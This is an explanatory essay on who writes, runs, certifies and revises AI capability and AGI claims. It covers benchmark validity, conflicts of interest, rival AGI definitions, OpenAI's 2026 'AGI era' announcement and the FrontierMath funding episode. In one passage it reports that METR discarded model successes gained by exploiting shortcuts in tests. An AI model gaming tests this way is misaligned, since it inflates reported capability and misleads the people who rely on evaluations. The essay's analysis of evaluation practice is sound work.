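# Who Defines and Certifies AI Capability: Conflicts of Interest, Outside Verification and the Power to Revise AGI and Benchmark Claims

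## What a capability claim is and who has a hand in it

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do a given thing, or that it has passed a given score or threshold. Examples are "this model writes working software", "this model scores 90% on a graduate science test" and "this model gives no real help to someone building a biological weapon". The largest such claim is that a system has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though authors define it differently. People usually back capability claims with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets them compare AI systems.

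*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a capability of a language model (a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce text) as a construct, meaning a theoretical quantity that cannot be measured directly, as a person's height can. The vocabulary for capabilities came from talk about people. When someone says that a colleague reasons well, listeners know roughly what else to expect of her, because these abilities tend to go together in people. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes how researchers applied this vocabulary to models and tested them for reasoning, theory of mind and even morality, in close analogy with tests for humans. It does not follow that these abilities also go together in models.

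### An invented example

Suppose a company announces that its new model scored 85% on a 100-question chemistry test and is therefore "expert level" in chemistry. The announcement contains a score and an inference from that score. An outsider could in principle check the score by running the test again, but that would not settle whether the score justifies calling the model "expert level."

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and broke each into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. In the chemistry case, the phenomenon is expertise in chemistry, the task is answering written questions, the metric is the share of answers that match the key, and the claim is "expert level". Of the articles in the review, 78.2% defined the phenomenon, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. "Expertise" would surely be contested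 too, since a working chemist might take it to mean the ability to plan a synthesis and notice when it is going wrong, which a written exam may not test. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

The hundred questions are a sample of possible chemistry questions, and a different hundred would have given a different score. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the AAIMES Network, an association of government AI institutes, gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89% for 83 right answers out of 100. The same calculation for 85 right answers gives about 77% to 91%, so if professional chemists average 80% on this test, the company cannot yet say that its model beats them. The company also may not know what chemists average. Only 32.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a comparison with a human baseline, and only 16% used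 uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Researchers use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, gives the example of a test of knowledge about pathogens, which may capture the ability to create a biological weapon or may only reflect general knowledge of microbiology.

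Tests already in use have this problem. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether tests of the same concept rank models alike, and whether they agree more with each other than with tests of other concepts. Capability tests often failed these checks. A reasoning test could agree as closely with tests of other abilities as with other reasoning tests. This does not prove that the tests are interchangeable, because better models may be better at most things. The accuracy score from BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests, and it is often the only bias result that developers publish with a commercial model.

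Test makers sometimes qualify terms like "expert-level". *Humanity's Last Exam*, which presents a very hard test across many subjects, states that high accuracy would demonstrate "expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions" as well as cutting-edge scientific knowledge. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes the sentence as an example of benchmark makers feeding a myth of human-like AI. That seems a little harsh on the quoted phrase, which claims much less than "expert-level" alone would, since most of an expert's work does not consist of closed-ended questions. But headlines can easily leave out the qualification.

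### The five jobs

Any capability claim, including the chemistry announcement, involves five jobs, which one company can do alone: writing the definition, paying for and owning the test, setting its conditions and running it, certifying the result, and revising the rule.

The definition is the written rule for what counts as having the capability. Here, someone decided that scoring 85% on this test makes a model "expert level", or decided that the phrase needed no rule. Whoever writes the rule has substantial influence over the result before anyone tests a model.

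Somebody also paid chemists to write the hundred questions, and somebody decides who may see them. Access matters because of contamination, which is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model can then answer from memory rather than ability. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) extends the term to answers that a model can find during the test, for instance by browsing the web. The usual defence is a holdout set, meaning questions or answers that the test's owner keeps from the developers. The AAIMES Network argues that a small holdout set gives little protection, because developers can use whatever part of the test is public to generate similar training data.

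Whoever runs the test makes choices that can change the result. The model runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and limits. The company may have allowed a calculator, or counted the best of ten attempts at each question. OpenAI cites an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute on simulated cyberattacks, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget. The tester also decides which successes to count. METR, an evaluation group, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. Its initial estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours, which fell to about 6 after human reviewers threw out the successes that came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests.

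Testers can even fit the harness to the questions by accident. The longer guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the AAIMES Network), *Best Practice* (2026), therefore recommends that evaluators split the questions, adjust prompts and settings on one part, and report the score from another part they have not looked at. It lists failing to do this among the most common and most consequential mistakes in evaluation.

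The certifier is whoever states publicly that the claim meets the definition, such as a panel, an auditor, the benchmark's owner or a public agency. In the chemistry example it is the company, since nobody else has made such a statement. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes outside checks by depth, from rerunning a test, to reviewing its method, to reviewing all the reasoning from results to conclusion. A certifier who has only rerun the chemistry test can confirm the 85% result but not whether the word "expert" is justified.

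Rules also need revising over time, because people find mistakes in answer keys and models improve until they all score near the top. Someone then needs revision authority, the recognised power to correct, replace or withdraw a definition or a test.

In practice developers hold most of these jobs. Rumman Chowdhury, then chief executive of the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, described the standard practice to a workshop in October 2024: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". The line comes from Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Two years later Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe much the same arrangement. Developers hold the data, logs and model access that testing requires, so they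 largely control what gets assessed, who tests, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. (Kalkar and her co-authors work at organisations that evaluate AI, so they have a stake of their own in more independent evaluation.)

Giving an outsider one job may change less than it seems to. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) separates authority over a test's design from control of the computing power, data, funding and model access the test depends on. In a 2025 joint testing exercise led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenya's AI Safety Institute built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but no document shows Kenya running a model. Across twelve African evaluation projects, authority over design without control of the infrastructure never gave evaluators more than partial independence. Twelve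 is a small sample, but the paper found a similar division among the mostly high-income countries in the joint exercises, where the institutes that led also ran the models.

Usually only one party reports a model's score on a given benchmark. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) found this for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in its collection of about 102,000 published results. That party is often a leaderboard rather than the developer, so the share of pairs scored only by the developer is lower. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Readers who have only one score can't tell whether another organisation's result would differ by that much.

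### First, second and third parties

Standards bodies classify testers by their role in a sale. In *Conformity Assessment Basics*, from the US standards agency NIST, the first party is generally the supplier, the second is the purchaser or user, and the third is an independent body with no interest in transactions between them. NIST puts government in a separate category.

AI researchers use the terms first, second and third party differently from NIST. *FLARE-AI* (2026) places evaluations on a spectrum of independence, from first-party (in-house) to second-party (contracted) to third-party (independent). Under that scheme, a laboratory that the chemistry company hires to test its model is a second party, though the Frontier Model Forum would call it a third-party assessor. A hospital that tests the model before buying it is a second party under NIST's definition but fits the *FLARE-AI* scheme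 poorly. A reader who sees "third-party tested" can therefore conclude little more than that the tester is outside the company.

### Conflicts of interest

A person or organisation that writes, runs, certifies or revises a test has a conflict of interest if they also have a stake in the result. Honest people often have conflicts of interest, since the term describes someone's position rather than their conduct.

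It can bend a result without any dishonesty. Suppose the chemistry company reviews the 15 questions its model got wrong, finds six with ambiguous wording, and asks the test's owner to drop them. The owner rightly agrees, and the score is now 85 out of 94, or 90%. But nobody reviewed the 85 questions the model got right, some of which presumably had ambiguous wording too. Branford and Kraft argue more generally that harm in benchmarking can come from normal, individually defensible practices, without explicit wrongdoing. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) likewise says that designers under pressure for impressive results may cherry-pick examples "intentionally or not".

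The most obvious stake is financial. An article in Tech Policy Press points out that many assessor organisations are small, which makes them vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies whose products they evaluate. This dependence is most direct under an auditee-pays arrangement, where the company chooses and pays its own examiner. Holding equity in the company creates a similar but less direct dependence, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit.

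One researcher can acquire several stakes in AI over a career. The disclosure in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists a salary from MLCommons, a non-profit that releases AI benchmarks, including one the paper analyses; financial interests in Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft and Taiwan Semiconductor; past work at Facebook and Twitter; and an accepted position at Google DeepMind. These ties don't suggest that the analysis is wrong.

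Access to models is a less visible stake. An evaluator who will need a company's future models has a reason to soften criticism of its current ones. Adan and colleagues cite the researcher Meredith Whittaker's argument that people who depend on industry infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might cost them access, even where nobody censors them. Free computing credits are a similar stake because the provider can withdraw them. *IBIB* (2026), a benchmark of business AI systems, gives a thorough disclosure. Its makers all work for Iterate.ai, which sells such systems and competes with several of the vendors in the ranking. They report that their employer paid the full running cost of $245.99 and that no vendor supplied research credits, discounted access, free use or early access.

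Reputation is the stake that nobody can sell or give up. A benchmark's creators want it to become the one everybody cites, and according to Branford and Kraft, the developer at the top of the ranking gains praise, downloads, citations and public trust.

Disclosing a conflict of interest lets readers discount a result or look for another test, but it does not correct any bias in the result, and it has to come in time. OpenAI paid for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know this, and it was disclosed only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) goes beyond disclosure and recommends that evaluators keep full editorial control and avoid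 both significant commercial ties with the developer and payments that depend on the outcome.

### Where accepted claims take effect

Most claims first appear in a launch announcement, and journalists then spread them. Branford and Kraft point to a March 2023 Forbes article on GPT-4 beating 90% of lawyers trying to pass the bar, although most people taking the bar are not yet lawyers. Buyers also rely on scores. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance for testers, says that good evaluation practice informs decisions about buying and implementing AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists investors and insurers among those who would rely on an auditor's conclusions. A claim can also have legal consequences between companies. A clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once made commercial rights depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

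A company that wants a high score for a launch announcement can have a reason to prefer a low one in safety decisions. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers' safety frameworks set capability thresholds, and crossing one triggers requirements for safeguards and a reassessment of the remaining risk. Readers therefore need to know what a score is used for before guessing in which direction it might be biased.

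Legislators have begun to write outside checks into law. Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, covering catastrophic risks. California's SB 813, which passed in September 2026, creates a state designation for independent verification organisations but does not require developers to use one.

### Five questions for any claim

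1. Who decided what "expert level" means, and did they write it down before they saw the score?
2. Who paid for the test, and who could see the questions or answers beforehand?
3. Who ran it, with what harness and how many attempts?
4. Who, apart from the company, states that the result meets the definition, and what did they check?
5. Who can correct or withdraw the rule, and how would the people who relied on the old one find out?

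## Writing the definition: who has defined AGI, and how

Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper for a nanotechnology conference, but hardly anyone noticed. He meant AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed and can do almost anything that otherwise needs human intelligence. In the early 2000s Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, suggested the same phrase for a book by the computer scientist Ben Goertzel, without knowing of Gubrud's paper. The book described AGI as systems with a "reasonable degree" of self-understanding and self-control that can learn to solve new problems. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, tells this history and asks what degree is reasonable and which problems count. The vagueness did little harm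 at the time, since Legg and Goertzel mainly wanted to distinguish their goal from programs that could do a single task. It matters more now that executives announce that AGI has arrived.

### What an author has to decide

Anyone defining AGI has to decide what to count. One option is economic output, meaning the work a system could take over from people. The argument for it is that AGI matters to most people because of its effect on work. The other main option is cognitive ability, such as memory and reasoning, which testers can examine before a system is deployed. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a comparison of AGI definitions and the interests behind them, objects to treating economic output as a measure of intelligence. A system can displace a worker because it is cheap, without matching the worker's mind, and it could match human thinking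 in areas where nobody pays for the work.

Breadth and depth are also separate properties. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues in Musser's Scientific American article *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the first large language models were general, though barely articulate, and that AGI therefore arrived with them. Someone who also requires depth will date AGI much later, or place it in the future.

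The threshold for AGI also depends heavily on whether a system is compared with the median adult, a well-educated adult, an expert in the field or the whole of humanity. An ordinary adult seems the natural reading of "human-level", but an employer thinking of replacing an accountant will want to know how the system compares with accountants.

A contract or a law needs a yes or no answer, which favours a single threshold. Researchers learn more from a profile, a set of separate scores, because current systems are "jagged", meaning very good at some things and poor at others that people find easy. A definition can also leave the measuring to its author, to an outside auditor or to anyone who wants to try.

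### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To apply this, someone would have to list the work and decide whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, how much supervision a highly autonomous system may need, and whether it has to be cheaper than a person or only better. The charter does not specify any of this or who should decide it. Aguilera Briones graded the definition "partial" on all five criteria in the paper, which are testability, breadth, clarity about autonomy, human comparison and stability over time. These are one researcher's grades, and independent raters have not yet tried the scheme.

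OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which omits the charter's references to autonomy and work. A system that answers every question better than a person but cannot carry out a project alone might meet this definition without meeting the charter's.

OpenAI, which wrote the charter's definition, sells AI models and can expect customers, investors and a place in history if people accept that it has built AGI. Its contract with Microsoft once gave it a further stake, and reportedly defined AGI differently, by $100 billion in profits. The charter could also put OpenAI at a disadvantage, because it includes a promise to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to AGI first. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.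 But OpenAI would presumably judge for itself whether a rival was close enough and safety-conscious enough to qualify.

OpenAI also has the authority to revise its definition of AGI. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles that put less weight on AGI than the charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). In *Our principles* the company promises to be transparent about when, how and why it changes its principles, but this gives outsiders no say in the changes.

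### Google DeepMind's levels and faculties

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has published two schemes. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues proposed levels of AGI, which grade a system separately on performance (how well it does tasks) and generality (how many kinds of task it can do). Above "no AI", the performance levels are Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the table of levels, in which a Virtuoso system reaches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults and a Superhuman one outperforms everybody. The chess computer Deep Blue counts as Virtuoso on performance but narrow on generality. Morris and colleagues rated the large models of 2023 as "emerging AGI", according to *AGI Defined*, a summary of their paper. Aguilera Briones notes that most earlier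 ideas of AGI correspond to the next level up, Competent. Morris and colleagues described what a suitable benchmark would need but did not build one, so the scheme has no fixed list of tasks.

In March 2026 a second team, which included Morris and Legg, tried to make the testing more concrete. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these eight.

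Their protocol has three stages. First, testers give the system a range of tasks that isolate each faculty, ideally from private question sets, and an independent third party audits both the tasks and the results. Testers then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. This gives a profile of ten percentages, each with its own uncertainty.

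Kahn reported that a system would need to match the median person on all ten faculties to count as AGI. Burnell and colleagues more cautiously write that such a system would probably perform well in many real-world settings, and they want further scrutiny even of one that reached the 99th percentile on every faculty. Their only firm conclusion is that a system that lags behind people in any one faculty does not match the generality of human intelligence.

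Scoring above the median on all ten faculties is also harder than it sounds. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do it (a half multiplied by itself ten times). Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share is larger, but it must be well below half, which means most people in the sample would fail the test Kahn describes. In another respect the bar has dropped since 2023, because the comparison group has changed from skilled adults to people who finished school. A model could draft contracts better than most school-leavers but worse than most lawyers.

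Google competes with OpenAI and sells its own Gemini models, so a demanding definition with many of its tests still missing makes a rival's claim to AGI harder to accept, though it does the same to Google's own. Aguilera Briones treats the laboratory's authorship of the 2023 levels as a fact about governance, not as evidence that Morris and colleagues graded strategically, and that seems right to me for both schemes. The requirement for an outside audit goes beyond what OpenAI's charter contains. To fill the gaps in testing, Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a public contest to design tests for five of the faculties, with a prize pool that Kahn puts at $200,000.

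### A score out of 100

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its thinking. They test for ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on more than a century of test results, using adapted versions of the tests psychologists give to people. Each ability is worth ten points, and an AGI must score all 100. They used this method to score two OpenAI models.

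| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

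Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth. Because the points are added, full marks in mathematics can make up for having no ability to store new memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) starts from the observation that people with an extreme deficiency in one ability usually function badly overall, and it combines the scores with an adjustable exponent, p. It expresses each ability as a fraction between 0 and 1, raises it to the power p, averages the ten results, and takes the p-th root. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57%. With p = ½ the same ten scores give about 49%. As p approaches zero the result falls to zero, because GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage. The measured distance to AGI therefore depends heavily on how the scores are combined, but whether a system counts as AGI does not, since every version gives 100% only to a system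 with full marks on everything.

The paper has 33 authors. Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, and most of the others work at universities. A few belong to smaller AI companies such as Gray Swan AI and Conjecture, but none lists OpenAI, Google or Anthropic as an employer. Their interests differ. An organisation that warns about powerful AI gains attention when scores rise quickly, while the psychologist Kevin McGrew, a co-author, has done much of the work on the theory behind the test. Anyone may do the measuring, by hand if necessary, which makes it hard for one company to control the result, but two honest testers could easily give different marks.

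Hendrycks and colleagues say they are defining human-level AI, "not economy-level AI", and they do not offer their score as a predictor of automation. A system could therefore score 100 and still not meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, for example because it lacked the specialist know-how that employers pay for.

### Chollet's learning efficiency and the Einstein test

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the machine-learning researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. He objects to measuring it by skill itself, because a system with unlimited practice can become very good at any task and still be unable to cope with a new one. His measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how much the new tasks differ from what it has already encountered. Suppose two programs start with the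 same knowledge and learn to play chess equally well, one after a hundred practice games and the other after a million. Chollet would call the first program more intelligent.

His ARC-AGI tests put this into practice with puzzles that people usually solve quickly. In the early versions, the solver sees a few grids of coloured cells change according to a hidden rule and has to apply the rule to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, places the solver in small interactive worlds without instructions. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to it. Aguilera Briones worries, more practically, that the tests may measure aptitude for a certain kind of puzzle.

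Chollet worked at Google when he wrote the paper. He has since co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the tests, and Ndea, a company trying to reach AGI by a different route from the big language-model developers. The foundation's standing depends on tests that the best models still fail, and Ndea would find it harder to explain its purpose if everyone agreed that a language model had already reached AGI.

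Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, says he has always defined AGI as a system that can exhibit all the cognitive abilities humans can. In February 2026 he suggested a test for it, which The News International's *New AGI benchmark* calls the "Einstein test". A system trained on knowledge up to 1911 would count as AGI if it came up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

The test fits the definition badly. Almost every human who has ever lived would fail it, and a system could conceivably pass while lacking ordinary abilities such as sensing the mood of a room. The test is appealing because a system could not pass by remembering the answer, provided that its training data contained no later documents. It would also be expensive, because it requires training a capable model from scratch on old texts, which few organisations other than companies like Google could do. Hassabis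 expects AGI in perhaps five to ten years. If the public accepted a rival's claim to have built AGI before then, his laboratory would lose the race its founders set out to win.

### September 2026: Astra and "the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and thought the model that would cross most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next.

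In September, three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived, but gave no test for it. He had said much the same in March, in response to an unusual test from the podcaster Lex Fridman: whether an AI could build a company worth $1 billion. Huang thought that AI could already do this, and added that the company need not keep its value because Fridman "didn't say forever". In the same conversation he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

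The AGI Society, an association that runs a conference and a journal on the subject, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) a week after the launch. It found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Brockman used the wording "generally smarter than humans", but it wrongly attributes that wording to the charter, which defines AGI differently. Journalists are likely to make this mistake when a company has two definitions in circulation.

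Because the claimants chose no test, the Society compared Astra against tests that others had proposed, from Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, to ARC-AGI-3. It concluded that Astra's results were evidence on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence, that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on others, and that no generally accepted test exists. The definitions above support a similar conclusion.

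To meet the charter's definition, Astra would have to outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI reported that it scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests multistep business workflows, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional tasks. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* says that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Astra below its predecessor on GDPval-AA v2, a test with tasks from 44 occupations. These results neither show that Astra meets the definition nor rule it out, because a percentage of tasks completed means little here without knowing how people do on the same tasks.

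Google DeepMind's 2026 framework could not provide an answer because in March the company was still looking for good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. In August, GPT-5 was still the latest model scored on Hendrycks and colleagues' website. The Einstein test cannot be used on Astra because Astra's training data presumably contains general relativity.

Even if all the tests existed, people defining AGI would still disagree about how to assess memory. Current models often keep track of things by writing notes to themselves and reading them later. Brockman told Stratechery that whether memory sits inside the model or in a scratchpad is a detail, and that what matters is whether the system can learn and adapt. Burnell and colleagues would largely agree, since they judge what a system accomplishes and recommend testing it together with its built-in tools. Hendrycks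 and colleagues want to know whether the system has the underlying ability, and they are wary of tasks that a system can solve by compensating for a missing one. The same model with the same notes could score well on memory in one scheme and badly in the other, and further testing would not settle which scheme to use.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% on the benchmark, which tests learning efficiency, in one harness and 62.7% in another. The foundation called this meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it had warned that a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI.

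In the same days, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By OpenAI's account, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proposed proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The proof had not yet been independently checked when the AGI Society wrote, but the Society noted that even if it holds, people who saw the announcement as support for Brockman's claim were crediting Astra with another model's work.

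### The replies

In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, said he would eat his hat if people could not find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He may well be right, but this standard is about as loose as Brockman's, because a critic can keep looking for such things indefinitely. More usefully, Walsh also said that ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of intelligence, adapting to new situations, and that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test.

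Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticised OpenAI's definitions. She asked why economic value, which depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward, should set the threshold for intelligence. She also asked which humans "generally smarter than humans" refers to, and what the system must be smarter at. She doesn't believe that Astra has reached AGI, arguing that there is no stable definition to judge it against. Strictly, that is a reason to reject the question, since it would count equally against a claim that Astra had definitely fallen short.

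The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The advisory firm Forrester made a similar complaint about Marcus in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* with 32 others, yet he answered Huang with a list of ten tasks from a bet, several of which look to Forrester more like superintelligence. Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had agreed that success on at least eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester has a point, since someone who helped write a definition ought to apply it first. But Marcus named his tasks and pass mark in advance, and the conflict of interest created by his bet is public.

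Goertzel, whose book spread the term, has used Astra and told Musser that it can only do what he can do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would need far less text and computing power than today's models.

### Whether vagueness serves the authors

According to Kahn, some critics think technology companies like the term "AGI" because it is ill-defined, which makes it easy to build hype by claiming big strides towards it. Aguilera Briones describes how a company raising money can use an economic definition to support the claim that AGI is near, and how a company dealing with regulators can use the same definition to support the claim that it is far off.

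The events of September give this some support. Huang made the most definite claim, and his company had sold the chips that trained Astra and put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the firm that built the data centre, who had called its site the birthplace of AGI. If Huang hoped to move share prices, he failed, since Roytburg (2026) reported in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that the market did not react.

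Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has a more innocent explanation for disagreement about AGI. He compares the search for AGI to driving to the Bay Area. From a thousand miles away, everyone in the car can agree on the destination. As they get close, they have to choose between San Francisco, Oakland and San Jose, and they find out that they never had the same place in mind. On this view, we should expect people to disagree when systems begin to meet some definitions of AGI and not others.

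Much of the evidence fits Irving's account. The term was already vague in Goertzel's book, long before anyone could sell a product with it. Brockman says OpenAI originally expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but that it hasn't happened that way. Agüera y Arcas and Hassabis both work at Google and reach opposite verdicts, so commercial interest cannot be the only thing deciding their views. Goertzel and Bach, who were using the term before the large companies took it up, still do not call today's models AGI, though their reasons are quite different.

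I think Irving is right about why there are so many definitions, but his comparison does less well at explaining why the people making the claim named none of them. Drivers close to the Bay Area normally start giving street addresses, and researchers have done something similar, moving from a sentence about human-level ability to lists of faculties, human samples and point scores. OpenAI had a written definition from 2018, imperfect but usable as a starting point, yet its president announced the AGI era and left users to decide what that meant. Around the same time, Altman was calling AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term". He may sincerely believe that, but it is still convenient for a company to get headlines from the word without having to meet any particular standard for using it.

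## Paying for a benchmark and owning its questions

Hard tests of AI capability are expensive because experts have to write the problems and other experts have to check them. The best-documented case is FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the non-profit research group Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The organisations with the most money for such tests are often the companies whose models the tests will measure.

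A company can fund a benchmark without conditions or ask for some control in return. If it owns the questions, it decides who may use them and for how long. If it can veto sharing, an outside mathematician who wants to check the answer key needs permission from the company whose score depends on it. If it controls disclosure, readers may think the test is independent until the company lets them know otherwise.

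Early access to the questions and answers probably helps a developer most, even if it never trains a model on them. Suppose a developer has twenty versions of a model, each of which would solve 20% of such problems in the long run. On a set of 300, luck moves each version's score by about 2.3 percentage points, and if the luck is independent, the best of the twenty will typically score about 24%. A developer that keeps the winner and repeats the process will drift towards models that suit these particular questions, which researchers call hill climbing. A commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, a LessWrong forum discussion, saw little harm in a private test that its owner runs only on new releases, but worried that OpenAI could run FrontierMath whenever it wanted.

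### How OpenAI came to own FrontierMath

The technology investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot of FrontierMath. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Epoch may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else. It also needed OpenAI's permission to publicly disclose the company's role.

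Epoch asked for that permission before it announced FrontierMath in November 2024, but received it only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI presented its o3 model and announced that it had solved 25.2% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch updated its paper that day with a sentence thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark". The sentence did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

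More than 60 mathematicians had written problems under confidentiality agreements, and many did not know that OpenAI was involved. In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained about this on LessWrong. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that the contract had kept Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier, according to Fortune (2025). He also acknowledged that OpenAI had "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on them, but only verbally.

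The contract kept Epoch AI from naming OpenAI in public, but Epoch concedes that it could have told the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, later wrote in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that it had told only the contributors who explicitly asked. Some might have declined the work had they known. One commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* thought that a number of contributors cared about AI safety and would not have wanted to help build a test to which OpenAI had exclusive access.

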